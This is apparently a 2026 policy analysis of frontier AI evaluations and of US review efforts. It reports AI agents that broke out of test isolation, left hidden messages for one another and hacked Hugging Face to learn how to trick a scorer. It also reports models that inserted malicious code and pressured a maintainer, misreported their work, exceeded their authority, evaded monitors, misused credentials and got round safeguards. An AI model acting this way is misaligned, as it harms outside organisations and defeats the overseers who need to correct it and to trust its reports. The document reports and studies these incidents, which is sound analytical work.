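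The UK AI Security Institute obtained less reassuring results. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which other AI models simulated the tools and the internet. Astra sometimes went beyond its assignment and tried to insert malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions left open whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited internet use. OpenAI included these results in the system card at launch, but Gooding complains that the launch announcement left them out while emphasising how well Astra respected limits.

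The AI Security Institute published a further evaluation on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The institute tested a pre-release version with the filters meant to block such activity switched off. Astra occasionally attacked other systems even after the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

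These figures do not show how often Astra would attack real projects. The institute considered simulation awareness the evaluation's main limitation, because the model might have behaved differently after noticing signs that nothing was real. A model could also score 0% because it lacked the skill to complete an attack, even if it was willing to try. Skill probably does not fully explain the difference between Astra and the older models, since Astra also engaged in a wider range of unauthorised activity at a higher rate than they did. However, Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval.

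Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. It saw little misbehaviour, but in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the length of reasoning, the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that its results were not substantial evidence of either good or bad alignment. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a similar caveat about its own tests to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), stating that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

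OpenAI paused work when it could not rule out that Astra was a very capable hacker, but it went ahead with the launch although Apollo could not tell whether Astra was well aligned and the British institute had seen it attack simulated projects. OpenAI added a monitoring system that can stop unauthorised activity. However, its own tests suggested that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when told to. Gooding notes that the system checks actions as they happen rather than before, so it may catch a harmful one too late.

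Opponents of evaluations say that companies should have to demonstrate safety, but that evaluations let them proceed until somebody else demonstrates a danger. That criticism applies to how OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra's alignment, but not to its cyber capability, where OpenAI acted before it had firm evidence of danger.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

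These were alignment evaluations, not capability tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that the issue was not simply that the model had become more powerful. The model had also become more persistent. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that it was better at avoiding "model laziness", where a model gives up before finishing a task. Persistence makes a model more useful, but a persistent model may also try to get past obstacles that were put there on purpose.

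The next release makes it clearer that something other than capability stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it too was rated Critical for cybersecurity, and that it was the first public OpenAI model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI released it with more monitoring and stricter filters in response to those ratings.

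A practical reason for the difference is that a company can block requests about hacking and leave most of the product intact, but a tendency to misreport completed work may appear in any task. Few customers want an agent that does this, so OpenAI might have cancelled the model for commercial reasons even if it had no concern about severe harm.

Pressures other than the test results may have contributed to the decision. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on AI agents. OpenAI had also recently disclosed several break-ins by its agents. Without these pressures, OpenAI might have responded to the same test results by adding safeguards and launching the model.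 The British institute's earlier findings on GPT-6 Astra may also have drawn attention to the problem, but Jain attributed the decision to internal tests.

OpenAI permanently cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but planned to reuse much of the work behind it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problems and use further training to reward the right behaviour. That training could make the model more honest, or only teach it to behave well in situations that look like tests. Because these models so often suspect they are being tested, good scores alone cannot show which has happened.

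### Withheld models that stay in use

When a company withholds a model, the public can't misuse it, but the company can still use it internally. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November report in Axios, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than anything they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some people in the field were discussing whether to keep the best models for internal use only, and others whether to stop training new ones.

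The sources were anonymous, and rumours of a secret, very powerful model can help a company's reputation. But internal use carries risks whether or not those rumours are true. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

Internal use can be riskier in some ways, because the model may work close to the code, passwords and computers that the company uses to build its next model. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and flagged 34 cases of more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. In one, Astra extracted a password-like credential and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. In another, it changed a script to get round a safeguard. If Astra's rate of about one case in 1,600 tasks held in real use, a company that ran a million such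 tasks would see around 600 cases.

Withholding a model works best against misuse. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview kept a hacking tool away from most of the people who might have abused it. GPT-6.1 Astra's main faults were dishonesty and exceeding its authority, which could do damage inside OpenAI as well as outside. Cancelling its release protected millions of customers from those faults, but it did not protect OpenAI's own systems.

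To deal with this, OpenAI had already encrypted the Astra models' weights and limited who could reach them. It had also begun to require alignment tests, followed by a period of restricted use, before staff could use a new version widely as a coding agent. In principle, a bad result can therefore hold back internal use too. But OpenAI runs these tests and judges the results itself. Outside evaluators mostly receive models that are approaching release, so they may never see one that the company intends to keep for internal use.

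### How much the tests changed

Both Astra cases fit the claim that outside evaluations have never forced a company to hold back a model. OpenAI acted voluntarily, and the outside results had no visible effect on either release date. But it is too strong to say that outside evaluations have never constrained a model. For example, OpenAI patched the weaknesses that the British institute found in ChatGPT agent's safeguards, which changed what people could do with the product, although they could still buy it.

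Outside tests can also help people who have no say over a release. On 1 December the institute published results from a simulated company network with much better defences than its earlier ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every completed run, while Sol never did. The models had no safeguards, no security staff opposed them, and a mistake in the network's setup gave them a better starting position than the institute intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

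GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks by then. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, the institute had tested a pre-release version and the public version had stricter safeguards. The advice was still useful, since defenders must also prepare for models without such safeguards, but it would have been more useful before the launch.

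OpenAI's own tests had more effect on releases, but only briefly. The capability tests delayed GPT-6 Astra by four weeks at most. After cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI took seven weeks to release a replacement. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks beyond the planned October launch for that model. It did better than GPT-6 Astra at lower cost on one of OpenAI's chosen benchmarks.

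A few weeks' delay does little by itself to prevent a catastrophe. It mattered mainly because OpenAI used the time to improve security and build monitoring, some of which continued after the launch. The company could weaken those measures later, just as it decided in August what its Critical standard would require. The strongest argument for a law is that a regulator could hold OpenAI to a standard the company had not written itself. But the regulator would still need tests like these to know when a model had reached the Critical level.

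## Tests in which AI agents broke into outside systems

To measure how well a model can hack, evaluators usually switch off some of its safeguards and tell it to attack a practice target. In 2026 several models under test attacked real organisations instead, without being asked to. In several cases neither the testers nor the victims noticed at the time. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues had listed harm during testing as a hazard.

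### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models, without the safeguards it puts on its products, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each agent (a copy of a model working through a task with software tools) was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models had never solved 198 of these tasks. Agents stuck on them rarely gave up. They found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, looked for help there, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the tasks they discussed in their messages, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

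Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports that about 1,200 agents used the shared messages between 7 and 13 July and that about 700 joined the attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

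Within four hours, the agents had found a general method of getting the answers without solving the tasks. OpenAI's version of the automatic scorer did not check for answers obtained this way, so days of further hacking could not have improved their scores. But some agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would reject such answers. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

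The agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data. Some agents declined to take part, and one called the others' actions "clearly unethical".

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service, and the security team repaired it without realising how the agents had been using it. The cyber tests then resumed. OpenAI already had a monitoring system for many of its training runs, but it ran no such monitor on these evaluations. OpenAI later calculated that the current version of the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced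 it to its own agents four days later.

OpenAI and METR had agreed to limit the outside investigation to the agents' behaviour, so the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes. METR took no payment. It has since called for fuller investigations, which could take weeks or months. According to The Decoder, investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's fixes would work.

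### Misconfigured tests at Irregular

After OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The tests came from Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

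The models used only basic techniques. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software online, and it ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Other developers had used Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a model had attacked a real website that happened to have the same name as a fictional target. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports a similar breach by a Meta model, and Google later confirmed three more.

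| Developer | What its models broke into | When the public learned of it (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations, in the cases first disclosed | 30 July |
| OpenAI | One website | 4 August |
| Meta | One organisation | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies | September |

Google's incidents happened in May, and Irregular told the company about them in late July. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce them because its Gemini model had stopped itself each time and its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a poor reason for not announcing them, since the model stopped only after it had entered the companies' systems. There may be further cases, as The Record found that Irregular's published findings did not specify the total number of incidents.

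Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September. In its later assessment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

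Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. Its alignment evaluations before release had not shown that the problem was this severe. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

### The British institute's live-internet runs

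The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

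In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented harm.

Errors in the instructions led some agents to conclude that they could not finish the exercise within the rules. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had what they needed, so the errors don't fully explain their behaviour. AISI had not told the agents to keep away from outside people and services because it assumed that models with alignment training did not need to be told.

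The evaluation began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

### Pauses and new rules for testing

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. Internal tests resumed fairly soon, but outside testing of unreleased models stayed on hold for several weeks. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the outside testing had restarted. The company also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August.

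OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case which could restart. The response also included a two-week break from reinforcement learning before the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive a top-priority alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

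Anthropic also wrote rules for outside groups that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, a test should have no internet access, and testers should confirm this before every evaluation. They should also check that the task can be solved, since agents given an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. The instructions should forbid the model from using the internet, rather than tell it that there is no internet, and a monitor should end any run in which the model goes beyond the test's limits. AISI is making similar changes.

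These rules address the known causes well, but they make testing more expensive. A large developer can pay for secure systems and constant monitoring more easily than a small evaluation group, so fewer outsiders might be able to test the most capable models.

Isolation can also make a test less realistic. AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra had this drawback because they used a simulated internet, though they put no real project at risk. Evaluators who want to know how a model behaves on real systems may have to accept some of the danger that the new rules are meant to remove.

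### The Senate and Federal Trade Commission inquiries

On 7 August, two days after Meta's disclosure, senators sent the company a letter asking about it (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). The letter described the breaches by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic models as the first publicly confirmed cases of leading AI models attacking real people and companies on their own.

The origins of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry are less clear. The FTC, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says the inquiry began "this summer". Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) reports that it was already under way when OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face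 attack, in which case the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

Officials said the FTC was investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The inquiry soon extended to the incidents. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October the agency demanded documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with some of the companies' marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they knew. This could discourage exaggerated claims, but it could also make companies more reluctant to publish bad results that lawyers might use against them.

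*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR. A federal investigation will be harder on a small nonprofit like METR than on OpenAI, even if the FTC finds nothing wrong.

### Whether the tests created the danger or revealed it

One can read these incidents as a case against such tests. Without the tests, the models would probably not have broken into most of these organisations' systems, at least for the time being. The evaluators had told the models to attack something, removed their safeguards and in some cases given them tasks they could not complete. Anthropic points out that cyber evaluations favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI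 found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT.

The behaviour began before the tests. OpenAI's agents first left each other messages during training in May, and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that could reward cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations, while Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This suggests that faulty training tasks can make a model prone to attack, and that a hacking test then gives it the opportunity.

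Further incidents followed during training, so ending evaluations would not have prevented them. Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus* reports that by the end of September OpenAI had been telling government agencies and educational institutions that its models had accessed their websites without permission during training. OpenAI also reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got around a restriction on its internet access. The company stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools.

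Training also differs from ordinary use, and in August AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, so the evidence does not show that customers would have encountered it. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the problem would have appeared in the developers' own work, where capable agents spend hours on difficult tasks with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

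The tests also gave less reliable warning than the second reading implies. They measured hacking ability, and a high score would not have shown that the model had attacked a real company. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and Google learned of its May incidents from Irregular. The developers started searching their records only after agents had attacked a company that noticed the attack. An investigator writing in Planned Obsolescence called the Hugging Face incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last, but that warning came from the damage rather than the test result.

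Suspending the tests probably sacrificed little warning of dangerous capabilities, because the main pause in outside testing lasted less than six weeks and covered one developer's unreleased models. OpenAI continued testing internally and found during those weeks that Astra might have reached the Critical level. A longer halt would be harder to justify unless developers also stopped training and using the models, because they would otherwise be working with agents whose abilities they no longer measured.

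## From cyber test results to federal review in the United States

In January 2025, on the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had told AI companies to share safety test results with the government before releasing new models. On 2 June 2026, he signed an order asking for something similar. Cyber tests, especially those of Claude Mythos Preview, were a major cause of this reversal. They also influenced the design of the government's review, which focuses on hacking ability, covers models chosen by the National Security Agency (NSA), and is voluntary for companies.

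### How far Mythos Preview prompted the order

Most accounts identify Mythos Preview as the main cause. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes it as the change since Trump revoked Biden's order. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, repeats the remark that "No one cared about AI until Mythos."

Officials' actions in the weeks after Anthropic's announcement fit this explanation. Vice President JD Vance warned the heads of several AI companies that such models could let attackers cripple small banks, hospitals and water plants, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The law firm Jones Walker notes that on 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme. By 5 May officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)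 reports that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block their release.

The order also resembles Project Glasswing in that it provides for "trusted partners" to get early access to models, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Other causes contributed. The Commerce Department already had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and on 5 May it announced more with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so part of the order extended an existing practice. Trump was about to visit China, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) mentions reports that the two countries might coordinate on AI. Also in May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's political movement urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

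Without Mythos Preview, an order like this would probably have come a few months later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview's first result on the British institute's simulated network, but OpenAI sold it as an ordinary product, which is less likely to alarm a politician than a company's refusal to sell. If GPT-5.5 had not prompted an order, the attack on Hugging Face in July probably would have.

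### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May. The White House cancelled the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry worried voluntary review could become licensing in practice and give China the lead.

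The executive order Trump signed gives the government up to 30 days with a model. The May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets out how the review should work. Officials from several agencies, including the Treasury and the NSA, develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government helps select those partners.

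The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although some summaries say it ends at public release. A developer that releases in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would therefore hand the model over well before the public could use it.

Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. When a high score would require safeguards under a developer's safety framework, the order only makes the model eligible for a government inspection with the developer's consent.

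Much of the rest of the order concerns defence. It creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. This could ease the main bottleneck in Project Glasswing, where people found flaws much faster than they fixed them. But the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Service also warns that the federal review could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if officials define covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short.

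### Why the government suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any power to license models, his administration sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban applied even inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off all users.

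A test of the model's safeguards apparently prompted the directive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details, but that it understood someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

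Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) adds that Amazon had reportedly raised concerns about Mythos with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, although he did not directly oversee AI testing. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American organisations and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, but kept some limits on Mythos 5 for organisations outside the United States.

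Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the finding look trivial, and outsiders have little evidence beyond its account. If that account is right, a weak result led to a harsher response than much stronger ones did. The British institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software projects had no visible effect on that model's release. The response seems to have depended on who received the result and what powers they had, since export controls let the Commerce Department act within days.

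In this case, users lost access to a model because of an outside finding, although the finding concerned the model's safeguards and came after the launch. The case therefore also qualifies the claim that no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to do anything.

Because of the suspension, Anthropic's later cooperation was not fully voluntary. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and investors could hardly ignore the risk that the government would suspend its products again.

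### The framework that the White House kept private

The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete, but it would not reveal what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed it to invited companies but did not let them photograph or scan it, so the companies largely had to rely on memory.

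The public knows about the framework from people at those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models, which stay on the developer's systems, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Various officials would take part, rather than a single office.

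Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but the government would see a model only after the developer had been using it internally, perhaps for months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so such a review would probably not have covered them.

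The framework excludes open models. A voluntary American process could do little about Chinese models. As a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers have no reason to care about. But the exclusion also covers American open models, and reviewing those before release would be especially useful because nobody can recall them afterwards.

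People who disagree about regulation both disliked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger rules, argued that a rulebook known only to the companies could not protect the public. Fortune (2026) reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Semafor reported industry concern that companies that had not been briefed would stay out because they didn't know what they would be joining.

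The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because developers could train their models on published questions. That reason does not apply to the rules on which models qualify and how officials handle those models. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

### The White House accord

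By September, AI agents had broken into several organisations during tests, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, including for biological and chemical threats, and to prevent them from hacking or getting into systems unexpectedly. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems. An external auditor assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees both the internal team and the auditor.

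The accord covers more dangers than the order, and it addresses the behaviour behind the summer's incidents. But Trump called it "self-policing", and the companies hire their own auditors. The accord says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

The administration followed up with a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed there to hire an auditor and form the internal team by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by the same date. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, but the White House announced no penalty for missing them.

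### A bill for mandatory review

On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would keep the NSA as reviewer but make the review compulsory. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules. Developers would have to give the NSA access before first releasing a covered model and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about the model's training, safety tests and planned use.

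| | Executive order and framework | White House accord | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, framework completed in August | Voluntary, signed by six companies | Introduced, not law |
| Who checks the model | The NSA and other officials | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | The NSA |
| Main dangers | Cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models getting into systems unexpectedly | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
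| Length of review | Up to 30 days | Not specified | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
| Result of an adverse finding | Not specified | The internal team fixes the problem | The developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment |

If the government does not finish its review on time, the bill would let the developer deploy the model anyway. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but a dangerous model could be released because the agency was too busy to finish reviewing it. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models, and the bill would also require reviews of major updates.

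The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, and it was still in committee in mid-November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Gottheimer was already talking about what the next Congress could do, so the bill is better evidence of what some legislators want than of what companies will soon have to do.

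### Who should have to prove what

Some campaigners for stricter rules object that regulation built on evaluations lets a developer build and release what it likes unless someone else shows that a particular model is dangerous. They want to put the burden of proof on the developer. Leading researchers warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and they still disagree widely about how likely that is and how to prevent it. The campaigners argue that if experts reasonably disagree about whether a research programme could kill everyone, the companies running it should stop until they can show that it won't.

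The critics also think that testing crowds out stricter rules because it takes up money and talented people that could go into campaigning for limits on models. Evaluators who need a company's permission to test its models may also keep quiet about how dangerous they think the technology is, and the public may take their silence as reassurance.

Defenders reply that legislators can't easily require a test that nobody knows how to run. Once tests and testing organisations exist, a law only has to require what some companies already do. Defenders also point out that AI development is legal unless legislators decide otherwise, so anyone who wants a restriction has to persuade them, and test results help with that.

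They draw a comparison with the gradual growth of drug regulation. For a long time, Americans could sell almost any medicine. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it after a waiting period unless the regulator objected. Congress did not require the regulator's approval and proof that the drug worked until 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States.

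Like the 1938 law, the American AI Security Act lets the developer go ahead if the reviewer misses its deadline. If AI law followed the same path as drug law, this weak rule could later become a strict one. But Congress passed both drug laws after disasters. Waiting for a disaster is tolerable with most cyberattacks, because people can still tighten the rules afterwards. They could not do so after a catastrophe that ended civilisation, which is what the critics care about most.

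A law that imposed the critics' standard, proof of safety, would for now amount to a ban on the most capable models, because current tests cannot rule out dangerous abilities. Many of the critics would welcome such a ban. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a halt is justified and achievable, which better tests would not settle.

Events in Washington in 2026 mostly favour the defenders of evaluations on crowding out. The administration cancelled the signing of a voluntary order after a telephone call, so it was not going to ban frontier models, with or without evaluations. The cyber results also seem to have increased demand for binding rules, since Bannon's group called for mandatory testing within weeks of the Mythos announcement. The critics may have a better case about earlier years, when donors could have paid for more campaigning, but nobody has measured what that would have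 achieved.

The critics are largely right that the burden of proof falls on the government. Under the executive order, the government is expected to find the danger but gets no new power to act on what it finds. Even under the bill, a model can go ahead if the NSA doesn't finish in time.

### What the focus on cyber tests displaced

The executive order does not call for a benchmark of biological risk, although a new pathogen could more plausibly end civilisation than a cyberattack could. It also does not address how models behave. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was dishonest and exceeded its authority, and a benchmark of hacking ability would not measure either fault.

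The event that prompted the order probably explains part of this. Mythos Preview alarmed officials because outsiders might use it to attack banks and hospitals, so the officials designed a check on models' hacking ability before release. If the Hugging Face attack had come first, they might have started with rules on how companies monitor and contain models during testing. The framework was finished about two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in that attack. In September, Axios reported that the framework still had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models.

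Later steps have filled some of these gaps. The accord covers biological threats and models that get into other systems. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Trump's new Super Intelligence Force told companies in October to report incidents. The force is a group of senior officials given 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

Congress also continued to consider broader laws. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes two senators' 2025 proposal, made well before Mythos Preview, for compulsory testing by the Department of Energy. Two days after Trump signed his order, a bipartisan group in the House published a draft of the Great American AI Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would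 give the Commerce Department's testing centre $100 million a year and require large developers to report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would also have to publish assessments of their models' risks and hire licensed auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

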